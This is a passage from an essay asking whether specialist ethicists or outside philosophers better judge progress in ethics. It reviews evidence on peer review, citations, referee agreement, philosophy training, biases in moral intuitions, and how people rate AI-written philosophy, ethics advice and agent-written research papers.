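We would expect this result if the argument from defeaters is right, since outsiders who miss objections will give higher scores than insiders do. But Boudreau and colleagues did not measure how the projects turned out, so the insiders may have seen real weaknesses or been too strict about small ones. The lower scores for novel work are also a problem for anyone who wants experts to identify progress, since experts who mark down the most original proposals in their field may miss some of its largest advances.

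The different measures of closeness may explain part of the disagreement with Li. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably already respects her work, whereas a reviewer who studies the same disease may think everyone else is studying it the wrong way. In ethics, a utilitarian and a Kantian who both write about promises share a subject but have little sympathy for each other's approach.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, did look at outcomes. They analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder in Denmark. To measure a reviewer's expertise, they used language models to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications. They then followed the funded projects for at least five years, counting publications, citations and attention outside universities.

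Overall, the reviewers' scores predicted success poorly. Scores from reviewers with expertise in the proposal's specific area did predict it, but scores from those with average or little expertise did not. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on the decisions, but their scores were no more predictive. If the same is true in philosophy, a famous philosopher of language might sway a prize committee without helping it choose better essays.

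Franzoni and colleagues suggest why. A reviewer who doesn't understand a method has to take the applicant's word that it will work. A reviewer who understands the method but not the field can tell whether it would work in principle, but not whether it is better than what others are already trying. The philosopher of language is like the second reviewer when she reads a paper on average utilitarianism.

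The experts were accurate when they gave bad scores but made large errors when they gave good ones, because they overrated proposals in their own area. This is compatible with the finding that experts are harsher, since a reviewer can be severe with most proposals and still expect too much of the few she likes. The experts may have exaggerated the importance of their own topic or tried to promote it, but the study did not test these explanations.

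These results are limited because the foundation did not assign proposals to reviewers at random, and only funded projects had outcomes to count, though the analysis includes statistical corrections for this. Franzoni and Stanaj have registered a trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, that randomly assigns proposals to reviewers and measures how far their predictions are from the truth. It was due to run from December 2025 to January 2026. Stanaj's dissertation, *Expert decision-making in research funding*, recommends that funders keep using specialists but balance them with people who have other perspectives.

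The best recent evidence that insiders don't judge better comes from forecasting. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined predictions about the results of 100 social science projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's field did not help, and people who were more confident were less accurate. But predicting a result is different from judging whether it is an advance. Someone might correctly predict that a reminder will get more people to vote without knowing that ten earlier studies had already shown this.

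### Why citations are a poor measure in ethics

Li's study and the one by Franzoni and colleagues both relied heavily on citations to tell which research was good. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) explains that experts on citation data think citations capture only one aspect of quality, the research's impact on other research, and capture even that imperfectly. Judged by citations, the referees who accepted Tai's rediscovery of the trapezoidal rule did very well, because the paper is much cited, even though its method was already known.

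Citation counts are a less reliable measure of quality in ethics than in medicine. A philosopher who defends an outrageous conclusion may get hundreds of citations from people explaining why he is wrong. A paper that settles a small question may get very few, because it leaves nothing to argue about. Medical researchers also cite work they disagree with, but they eventually find out whether a treatment helps patients, and ethicists get no such feedback.

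Using citations to compare insiders with outsiders would also be close to circular. Suppose ethicists and philosophers of language score a hundred papers on average utilitarianism, and the ethicists' scores match later citations better. Most of those citations come from other ethicists, so this would show that ethicists are good at predicting what ethicists will discuss. A philosopher of language who thought the debate rested on a confusion would do badly on this test even if she was right.

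How useful citations are as a measure of progress depends on what progress is. If it is agreement on true answers, citations are almost useless, because they don't even show who agreed. If it is growth in a field's understanding, citations are at least evidence that people noticed a paper, and a paper that nobody reads can hardly contribute. A better test might give judges papers that omit a serious published objection and count how many judges raise it. This would measure knowledge of the debate without requiring anyone to know which moral theory is true.

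### How much do referees agree?

Another test that doesn't rely on citations is whether referees agree with each other. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal refereeing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. They reported an average kappa of 0.17. A kappa of 0 means referees agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If two referees each recommend half of all papers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree about 59% of the time.

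Two referees who agree on only about 59% of papers may still be fairly good judges. Suppose each paper either deserves publication or doesn't, and each referee independently gets it right 71% of the time. Both are right on about 50% of papers and both are wrong on about 8%, so they agree on about 59%. Referees who share a prejudice could agree far more often and be less accurate. For example, a panel of Kantians might unanimously reject a good defence of utilitarianism.

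Reviewers find it especially hard to agree when all the proposals are good. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reviewers score the same NIH applications, all of which had eventually won funding, and found no agreement about their quality. They suggested that the process is not designed to distinguish good proposals from great ones. But *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants, found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. According to Franzoni and colleagues, that study and a later reanalysis together show that scores predict success well among the top-ranked proposals but only weakly near the cut-off for funding, where small differences in score decide who gets the money.

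Leading philosophy journals try to make this kind of fine distinction. Levy reports in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) that many reject more than 90% of submissions, and that *Ethics* and *The Philosophical Review* accept a smaller share than *Science* or *Nature*. He thinks these journals receive more excellent papers than they can print, and that luck largely decides which of them are published. He also doubts that there is a precise ranking of papers for referees to discover. If he is right, two ethicists can disagree about which paper to publish without either being a bad judge.

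### Judging an argument by its surroundings

One of Levy's examples is Jason Stanley's book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. Stanley noted that it was the fifth most cited recent work in four of the most prestigious philosophy journals, and that three of those journals had rejected the paper it grew out of. Levy does not take this as proof that the referees judged badly, because readers now have evidence the referees lacked. They know that a leading press published the book, that its author became a professor at Yale, and that many philosophers thought it worth answering. Levy says he has not read the book but is very confident that it is excellent.

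Levy argues that an author's reputation is often real evidence of quality and that it also rightly affects how people read, though many philosophers would call this prestige bias and insist that an argument is only as good as its premises and steps. Every argument has gaps, and a reader who trusts the author will try to fill them, while a reader who doesn't may treat the same gap as a fatal flaw.

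Levy illustrates this with a sentence by the Marxist philosopher Étienne Balibar about how class struggle shapes history. G. A. Cohen, who had become disillusioned with Balibar's school of Marxism, offered it as an example of nonsense that nobody could make clear. Harry Frankfurt, who Levy suspects had no great background in Marxism, explained it in one plain sentence. The outsider read it better because Cohen had lost the patience to look for a sensible meaning.

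An obvious difficulty for Levy's view is that a reputation is only as reliable as the judgements that created it, and someone had to make the first of those without knowing what others would think. He accepts that fame can snowball, and that a paper may become central to a debate because a prominent philosopher happened to reply to it. In a 1982 study, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took articles that psychology journals had already published, changed the authors' names and institutions, and sent them back to the same journals. Nine reached the referees, who rejected eight, usually citing flaws in the methods. Levy isn't surprised, since the new referees had less evidence of quality. But a critic could say that the original referees overlooked real flaws because the authors were from famous institutions, and the study can't show which set of referees was right.

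Philosophy journals usually hide the author's name from referees, so a referee often has only the text. If Levy is right, we should expect an unsigned chapter by Parfit to get a less generous reading than a signed one, even from people who can recognise good philosophy. The philosopher of language would have to rely on clues in the paper, such as good writing and citations of recent work, to decide how generous to be, and a skilful author can supply those clues without having a good argument.

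An ethicist who reviews an anonymous paper still has some context that an outsider may lack. Suppose the author assumes without argument that we can measure everyone's welfare on a single scale. A philosopher of language might think this assumption ruins the paper. The ethicist knows that both critics and defenders of average utilitarianism usually make it, so it is not a weakness particular to this paper. But she may be so used to the assumption that she no longer asks whether it is true.

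Levy thinks referees can agree more easily on whether a paper is competent than on whether it is excellent. He says that to judge competence, a referee has to assess whether the arguments are cogent, the writing is comprehensible, the author cites enough of the relevant literature, she interprets other people's work defensibly, and her point is at least slightly new or underappreciated. The philosopher of language can't judge the last three from the paper alone.

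## Does philosophical training make people better judges of arguments?

Of the things Levy says a referee has to assess, the philosopher of language has the best chance of judging the first well, which is whether the arguments are cogent. Like the ethicist, she has spent years learning to do that. Philosophical training might make someone better at reasoning in general, help her judge an argument without being swayed by what she already believes, or make her judgements about moral cases more reliable. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, with quite different results.

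### Philosophy students and reasoning tests

Philosophers have known since the 1980s that philosophy majors do remarkably well on the admission tests for American law schools (the LSAT) and graduate schools (the GRE). Philosophy departments advertise these results, but they may only mean that people who reason well choose philosophy. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, for example, were already much better than average at questions like this one: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100.

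A randomised experiment would settle the question, but few students would agree to have their major assigned at random. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) instead used survey records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students reported their scores on the SAT, which they had taken before college, and some later reported GRE or LSAT scores. More recent students also rated their own curiosity, rigour and open-mindedness at the start and end of college. Prinzing and Vazquez could therefore compare philosophy majors with other students who had started with similar scores.

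Better students did choose philosophy. A score one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT went with 57% greater odds of majoring in it. But philosophy majors still came out ahead on most measures after adjusting for where they started:

| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors | Other students | Difference in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy among majors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
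| GRE, verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE, quantitative | – | – | Not significant | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | – | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | – | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

These differences are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a philosophy major would score higher on the LSAT than another student with the same SAT scores about 60% of the time.

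The averages would also be misleading if only the best philosophy majors took these tests, while both strong and middling students from other subjects did. SAT scores should then predict test-taking more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this. They got similar results with a second method that accounted for factors such as family income, religion and parents' education.

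A more serious problem is that the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning. If people who are good at logic tend to choose philosophy, philosophy majors would do better on the LSAT than their SAT scores predict, even without learning anything at college. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge this and suggest that future researchers give students the same reasoning test at the start and end of their degrees. The self-ratings have a different weakness, since philosophy majors may just have learned to describe themselves as open-minded. The American Philosophical Association, which has an interest in the answer, funded the research, as Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in a popular article with the same title.

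Smaller studies have had mixed results. In 1991 the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than schoolteachers and other comparison groups, but she tested only five of them. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that a 40-hour course in formal logic did not help undergraduates with a well-known puzzle. In its usual version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and you have to say which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

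If philosophy improves people's reasoning, this supports the separation view. In a typical LSAT question, the reader has to find an assumption or a flaw in a short argument, using only what is on the page. A judge does much the same when she checks whether a conclusion follows. We have no evidence that students need to study ethics to get this benefit, because Prinzing and Vazquez did not compare students who focused on different areas of philosophy. So an editor has some reason to prefer the philosopher of language to an equally clever chemist, but this gives him no reason to prefer her to the ethicist, who has had the same training.

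### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

A referee who reasons well can still overrate arguments for conclusions she likes. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes an experiment on this by Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues. They gave two passages about smoking and addiction to 20 first-year psychology students and 20 psychologists, who were advanced doctoral students or had recently finished their doctorates. Each passage mixed plausible and implausible arguments. The researchers told both groups to judge the arguments by their quality and internal consistency, and to ignore their own opinions and prior knowledge.

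The psychologists judged about 80% of the arguments correctly and the students about 70%. The gap was wider for the weak arguments, of which the psychologists spotted nearly 80% and the students 60%. If the passages contained equal numbers of good and bad arguments, then the students recognised the good ones about as well as the psychologists did, and the psychologists had mostly learned to reject bad ones.

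The psychologists seem to have done better than the students partly because they followed the instructions. They checked for contradictions, circularity and similar faults over 40% of the time, compared with about 12% for the students. The students relied more often on intuition or prior opinion (43% compared with 27%), and made comments such as "that just doesn't sound plausible to me". The psychologists were also better at identifying the link between a claim and its evidence, such as the rule about people born in Bermuda in Toulmin's example about Harry.

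None of this shows that philosophers have a special skill. The psychologists probably had little or no formal training in logic, and von der Mühlen and colleagues think the psychologists picked up the skill by working as scientists. The psychologists may also have been more careful to begin with, or more eager to do well. Because smoking and addiction are close to their own subject, the experiment can't show whether they would judge arguments about promises or population size equally well. It is therefore weak evidence that the skill carries over from one field to another, as the separation view requires.

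In this experiment, ignoring what one knew was a good strategy because nobody needed background knowledge to give the right answer. A referee sometimes does need it. Forgetting that she has always disliked average utilitarianism helps her check whether the argument against it is valid, but she needs to use what she knows to judge whether someone has already answered the argument. An ethicist has to do both with the same paper, which may make it harder for her to put her opinions aside than for a philosopher of language, who has fewer opinions about ethics.

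### Are philosophers' judgements about cases any better?

Ethicists rely heavily on judgements about imagined cases, and psychologists have shown that irrelevant details, such as the order in which people read the cases or a small change in wording, can affect these judgements. Many early experiments tested undergraduates, so defenders of philosophy replied that professional philosophers are experts and would not make the same mistakes. This reply is called the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) explain in *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?* that it works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and less easily influenced by irrelevant factors.

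In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and people outside academia several kinds of moral case, including trolley problems, in different orders. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which principles the philosophers then accepted. Of the philosophers who considered diverting the trolley before they considered pushing a man in front of it, 62% said it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Of those who considered the cases in the reverse order, 46% did.

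Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two acts on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was diverting a runaway boxcar from five people to one, and the other was either pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Diverting the boxcar got an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) from people who read that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) from those who read it second.

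Order therefore also affected whether people treated the two cases alike. Both groups read the same two cases, but 45% rated them the same when pushing came first, compared with 24% when diverting came first.

The 104 professors who specialised in ethics showed no sign of being less affected by the order of the cases. Among those whose answers could be compared, 26% rated the two cases alike when diverting came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order either.

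The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless something is done. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die, so the first programme became one in which 600 die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

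Reading the numbers as minimums does not seem to explain why the philosophers' answers changed with the wording. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" means that at least 600 will die, it makes sense to prefer the safe programme in one version and the gamble in the other. But people who had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording were less affected by the wording of the next one. If they had simply been reading the numbers as minimums, we would expect them to answer as before.

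Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Still, the typical participant in this group spent about 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, while a referee may spend days on a paper. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson would treat pushing and diverting as equivalent in one order and not in the other, but they haven't found any level of expertise that makes a difference.

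### A small advantage with sharks

A later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), is slightly more favorable to ethicists. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one case, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can lure it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that mentioned the fisherman being killed instead.

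The change of wording clearly affected the laypeople but had no significant effect on the philosophers. In a case like the one about the disease, however, it affected both groups. Across all five cases, the effects were a little smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone.

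The shark result is also shaky. If you test five effects that don't exist, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Schwitzgebel asked about this in the comments, and Wiegmann replied that the result would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests, but that he would still bet on a successful replication.

Some of the findings against philosophers have also not held up. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judge a case differently depending on whether they or someone else would be acting, and that laypeople show the opposite pattern. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, and think it probably doesn't exist. Order effects and the framing effect in the disease problem are better tested.

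### Personality and free will

These studies mostly identified experts by their jobs, degrees or self-reports, but a professor of philosophy may know little about the particular question being studied. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz tried to fix this in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011). They asked people in Germany about compatibilism, the view that we can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Earlier studies had found that outgoing people are more inclined to accept it than shy people.

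The researchers tested participants' expertise with ten true-or-false statements. One false statement was that the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. Participants lost a point for each wrong answer, so guessing didn't help. Extraversion still predicted the judgements of people who knew the debate well.

The influence of temperament is a different problem from an order effect. If order affects a referee, her verdict depends partly on luck, and she might have given the opposite one on another day. If temperament affects verdicts, an outgoing referee may give the same verdict every time, but a shy one would give a different verdict, and neither would know why. The evidence is one study of one trait, and the study's topic, free will, is only partly a question in ethics. But the study suggests that knowing a debate doesn't stop a person's temperament from influencing which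 premises she finds plausible.

### Expertise without feedback

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman, Cameron Buckner and colleagues (2010) use psychologists' research on expertise to try to explain why philosophers, if they are experts, don't do better. Weather forecasters, chess players and livestock judges do much better than novices, while stockbrokers, clinical psychiatrists and people who make long-term political forecasts generally don't. The usual explanation is that people in the first group soon find out when they are wrong. Ethicists don't, so they would belong in the second group.

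The best reply so far is Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019). Bach defends philosophers' theories, not their intuitions, but says his argument could also support their intuitions if those come from theories they have absorbed. He distinguishes between procedural expertise, which is skill with the philosopher's tools, and content expertise, which is having and recognising accurate theories. Philosophers get plenty of feedback on their use of the tools, as when a teacher corrects a student who confuses "all" with "some", but they get no such feedback on whether consequentialism is true.

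Critics argue that because philosophers disagree, they can't recognise a true theory. Bach replies that the profession as a whole may not know which theories are true even though some of its members do, just as jazz musicians as a group can't play the flute although jazz flautists can. He adds that if some philosophers are reliable, philosophers on average will have more accurate theories than novices.

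That last step works only if the other philosophers are not much worse than novices. Suppose novices pick the better of two theories half the time. If a tenth of philosophers do so 90% of the time, but bad teaching has reduced the rest to 40%, philosophers on average pick the better theory only 45% of the time. Bach admits there is no guarantee against this. Even if he is right about the average, an editor wants to know which ethicists are reliable, and Bach thinks this is very hard to tell.

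Bach does explain how some philosophers might have become reliable. Everybody makes theories about everyday things, such as how the mice are getting into the basement, and often finds out whether they were right. Over time we learn, without being able to say exactly how, that good theories tend to be simple and explain a lot. A philosopher can then look for the same features in philosophical theories. He assumes without argument that these features are signs of truth in philosophy, as many people think they are in science.

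That assumption is hard to accept in ethics, for the same reason that Shulman's plan to choose methods by their track record might fail. You can learn that simple theories are usually right about mice without learning how much simplicity should count against an intuition about the surgeon.

Bach holds that a philosopher of language has as much experience of everyday theories as an ethicist. But he thinks this is not enough to judge theories in a specialised field, because someone who doesn't know the field's past and present problems is unlikely to understand what its theories ought to explain. Someone who has never heard of the Repugnant Conclusion, for example, might admire total utilitarianism for its simplicity without realising that it faces this objection.

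### What an ethicist knows about cases

An author decides which cases to include, in what order, and how to describe them. Suppose he wants to convince readers that it is wrong to divert the trolley. He can start with pushing the man off the footbridge, let them feel how bad that is, and only then ask about the side track. If referees react like the people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, this order will make his premise look more plausible, and an editor can't avoid the problem by choosing an ethicist as the referee.

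These experiments weaken the claim that specialists should judge ethics papers because they have better moral intuitions. Defenders of the separation view can say that the philosopher of language judges cases about as well as an ethicist does. But although the experiments give her a reason not to defer to the ethicist's reaction to the ten people in torment, they give her no reason to trust her own.

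These results don't affect the dependence view's main argument, which is about knowledge of objections and replies, because participants never had to find an objection to an argument or say whether someone had answered it. The test on free will measured knowledge of a debate, but only to check who the experts were.

Ethicists may also have a skill that these experiments didn't test. De Cruz argues in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From* that many philosophical intuitions come from ways of thinking that develop early in childhood, and that philosophers' special skill is in eliciting intuitions within professional debates. Thomson showed that skill when she thought of adding a loop to the side track. Her readers needed no training to react to the case, but few of them would have come up with it. An ethicist who finds diverting the trolley a little worse after reading about the footbridge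 can still point out that an author's explanation doesn't fit the loop case.

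## How well do people judge philosophy written by AI?

The philosopher of language may not know whether a person or an AI system wrote the paper on her desk. She learned to recognise good philosophy by reading human authors. A person who writes clearly about a hard question and answers the obvious objections has usually thought about it for a long time. An AI system can produce equally clear prose in a minute, whether or not the argument is any good. Several experiments have compared how people judge philosophical or moral writing by humans and by AI, mostly using texts much shorter than a journal article.

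### Eleven professors and a GPT model

For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars as raters. Each year from 2023 to 2025, the raters wrote questions they thought would best distinguish a person from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly assigned question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The raters then scored the unsigned answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric they had designed together.

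In 2023 GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 and the professors averaged 3.45. GPT-4 nearly caught up in 2024, with 3.75 against 3.82. In 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 4.35 against the professors' 3.91, and it was ahead on all six qualities:

| Quality | GPT-4.5 | Professors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
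| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

But in interviews, the same raters denied that AI could be original. One said that what AI calls synthesis is more like "splicing" concepts together. Another said that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the rubric missed some of what the raters value in philosophy, such as the willingness to question one's own premises. The raters may also have been prejudiced against AI and judged more fairly when they didn't know who had written what. Or their opinions of AI and their blind scores may have been about different things. One rater had challenged an AI system's argument for free will in conversation, and found that it kept returning to its original points or bringing in irrelevant theories. The blind test had no follow-up questions, so he could give a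 written answer high marks and think that the system couldn't defend it, without contradicting himself.

The originality scores are especially hard to interpret. On the rubric, a 1 means that an answer restates existing views, and a 5 means that it could advance the current scholarly conversation. A rater who doesn't know that conversation can't tell the difference. One sample question asks for a comparison of Taoist non-action with the Stoic principle of living in accordance with nature. A logician might find an answer strikingly original even if people who work on both traditions have read the same ideas many times. Readers who aren't looking for a source can easily mistake an old idea for a new one, as with the AI research proposals that turned out to be disguised copies.

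The professors may also not have done their best work. The study paid each participant 40 yuan (less than $6) a year. A specialist in aesthetics could get a question about free will. The professors' scores rose by almost half a point between 2023 and 2025, although the same 11 people wrote the answers every year. The questions may have become easier or the raters more generous, which might also explain part of the much larger rise in the AI models' scores.

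The study was also small. If every answer counted equally, one professor scoring 2.2 points higher on originality in 2025 would have closed that gap. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and don't say how long the answers were. By 2025, 12 raters remained according to their text, or 14 according to their table. Nine of the original 16 raters were students and four were professors, so most were junior to the people whose answers they scored. Two raters and one of the professors who wrote answers worked on ethics.

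We therefore can't tell whether the raters made a mistake. GPT-4.5 may have written better short answers than busy professors did. Explaining how Kant's ethics differs from utilitarianism requires accuracy and clarity but not a new idea. A referee has to judge whether an author has a new idea and can defend it over thirty pages, which nobody in this study had to do.

### Telling Dennett from a machine

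An earlier experiment tested whether people could tell who wrote a text, which has a definite answer. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a prominent American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and had the model answer each one four times. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

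Someone guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part were right only 51% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well, at 48%, while people without a background in philosophy were close to chance.

This gives the separation view some support, since general familiarity with philosophy seems to have helped a lot and expertise on Dennett seems to have added only a little. The support is limited because many of the blog's readers may also have known Dennett's work well, and because the answers were only 37 to 146 words long, which gave the experts little opportunity to use what they knew about how his views fit together.

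Recognising an author is also different from judging an argument. An expert who mistakes a machine's answer for Dennett's has judged only that it sounds like him, and may still think the answer is wrong. The experiment does show that sounding like a distinguished philosopher is poor evidence that he wrote the text, even for readers who know his work. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so the same test would probably be harder today.

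### Better advice than a philosopher's?

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American, the raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the difference in nuance was not significant.

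Style may explain some of this preference. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate short explanations of why certain acts are right or wrong, without telling them who had written each one. They rated GPT-4's explanations above the human ones on almost every measure. When the researchers asked which explanations came from a computer, participants guessed correctly more often than chance, possibly because the computer's seemed too good. But undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style.

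Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to reduce the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4 came out, so it couldn't have learned his answers in training. Without knowing who had written what, members of the public found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 59.6% of comparisons, business students in 51.3%, and experts (ethics academics and clergy) in 55.5%.

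Only 11 experts made these comparisons, in 2023, so the figure for experts is very uncertain. Experts in general could prefer GPT-4's advice anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time, so we can't tell from the study whether ethics experts are harder to impress than other people.

The comparison of Appiah's advice with GPT-4's tells us even less about who can judge progress in ethics, because useful advice doesn't have to be new. If a reader asks whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, the best reply may be something any sensible person would say. The advice wasn't meant to advance ethics, and nobody asked the raters whether it did.

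A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to referees because it tested whether knowing that AI wrote a text changes how people judge it. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of people said they would rather have it from a human expert than from an AI system. Among people who read both pieces of advice with labels, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Labeling therefore seems to have lowered the share who preferred the AI system's advice by about seven percentage points.

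That might be prejudice, but a label can also be useful evidence. If AI-written arguments more often have faults that readers overlook, a judge should read them more suspiciously, just as Levy thinks a judge may reasonably read a trusted author more generously. But to know how suspicious to be, the judge would need to know how often such arguments are bad, and in ethics we have no reliable way to count the bad ones.

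### Judges who knew the question

The only experiment among these with full-length papers and highly specialised judges had a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers that had just been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. (An AI agent can work on a task for days, searching the web and running programs without step-by-step instructions.) Each agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for the conference.

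The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had carried out hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems on their own, but the reviewers found the choice of experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impenetrable. One agent looked for a signal inside a model that would show when its data had changed. It tried a few signals, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The philosopher of language could have spotted that mistake too, because it would be a hasty generalisation in any subject.

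She could not have made another of the reviewer's criticisms, that the paper contributed nothing original. The reviewer named two earlier works that had covered the same material. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper also suspected that it largely confirmed what people already believed, but in the remarks that Kirgis and colleagues quote, it doesn't name anyone who had shown this before.

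The AI reviewer is a useful comparison because, like a generalist, it had not spent months on the question. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the most damaging ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. For example, the human reviewer of the other paper thought it a serious problem that the agent had handpicked the personality traits it studied. The AI reviewer also pointed this out but didn't make clear how much it mattered. Specialist knowledge may therefore help more with judging how serious faults are than with finding them.

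Another AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would also have been right both times. The graders on Bentham's Bulldog's escalating ladder would have to tell good work from better work, which is much harder than rejecting these two papers.

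These results don't establish that AI-written work impresses people until someone who knows the subject well reads it, mainly because the tasks were so different. Meng and colleagues' raters read short answers to questions that philosophers have discussed for centuries, while the agents in this experiment had to produce new research. The agents' papers might have failed with any competent reader. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. But prejudice probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the papers were so poor and the stricter AI reviewer agreed. To find out whether close knowledge of the question made a difference, someone could send the same papers to machine learning researchers who work on something else.

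Some evidence suggests that ordinary reviewers are easier to satisfy. In 2025, a developer submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at another AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such successes prove little, because developers can easily submit many papers and report only those that get in. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS organisers had two committees judge the same papers, they found that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

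Specialists don't always reject AI-written work either, as the article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* shows, though its thesis came from a human philosopher. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results from a second AI system, but both systems are from mid-2026, and the researchers plan to test newer ones. The rejections are evidence of what two systems could do at that time, and may not predict how good the next paper a referee receives will be.

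### Writing to win approval

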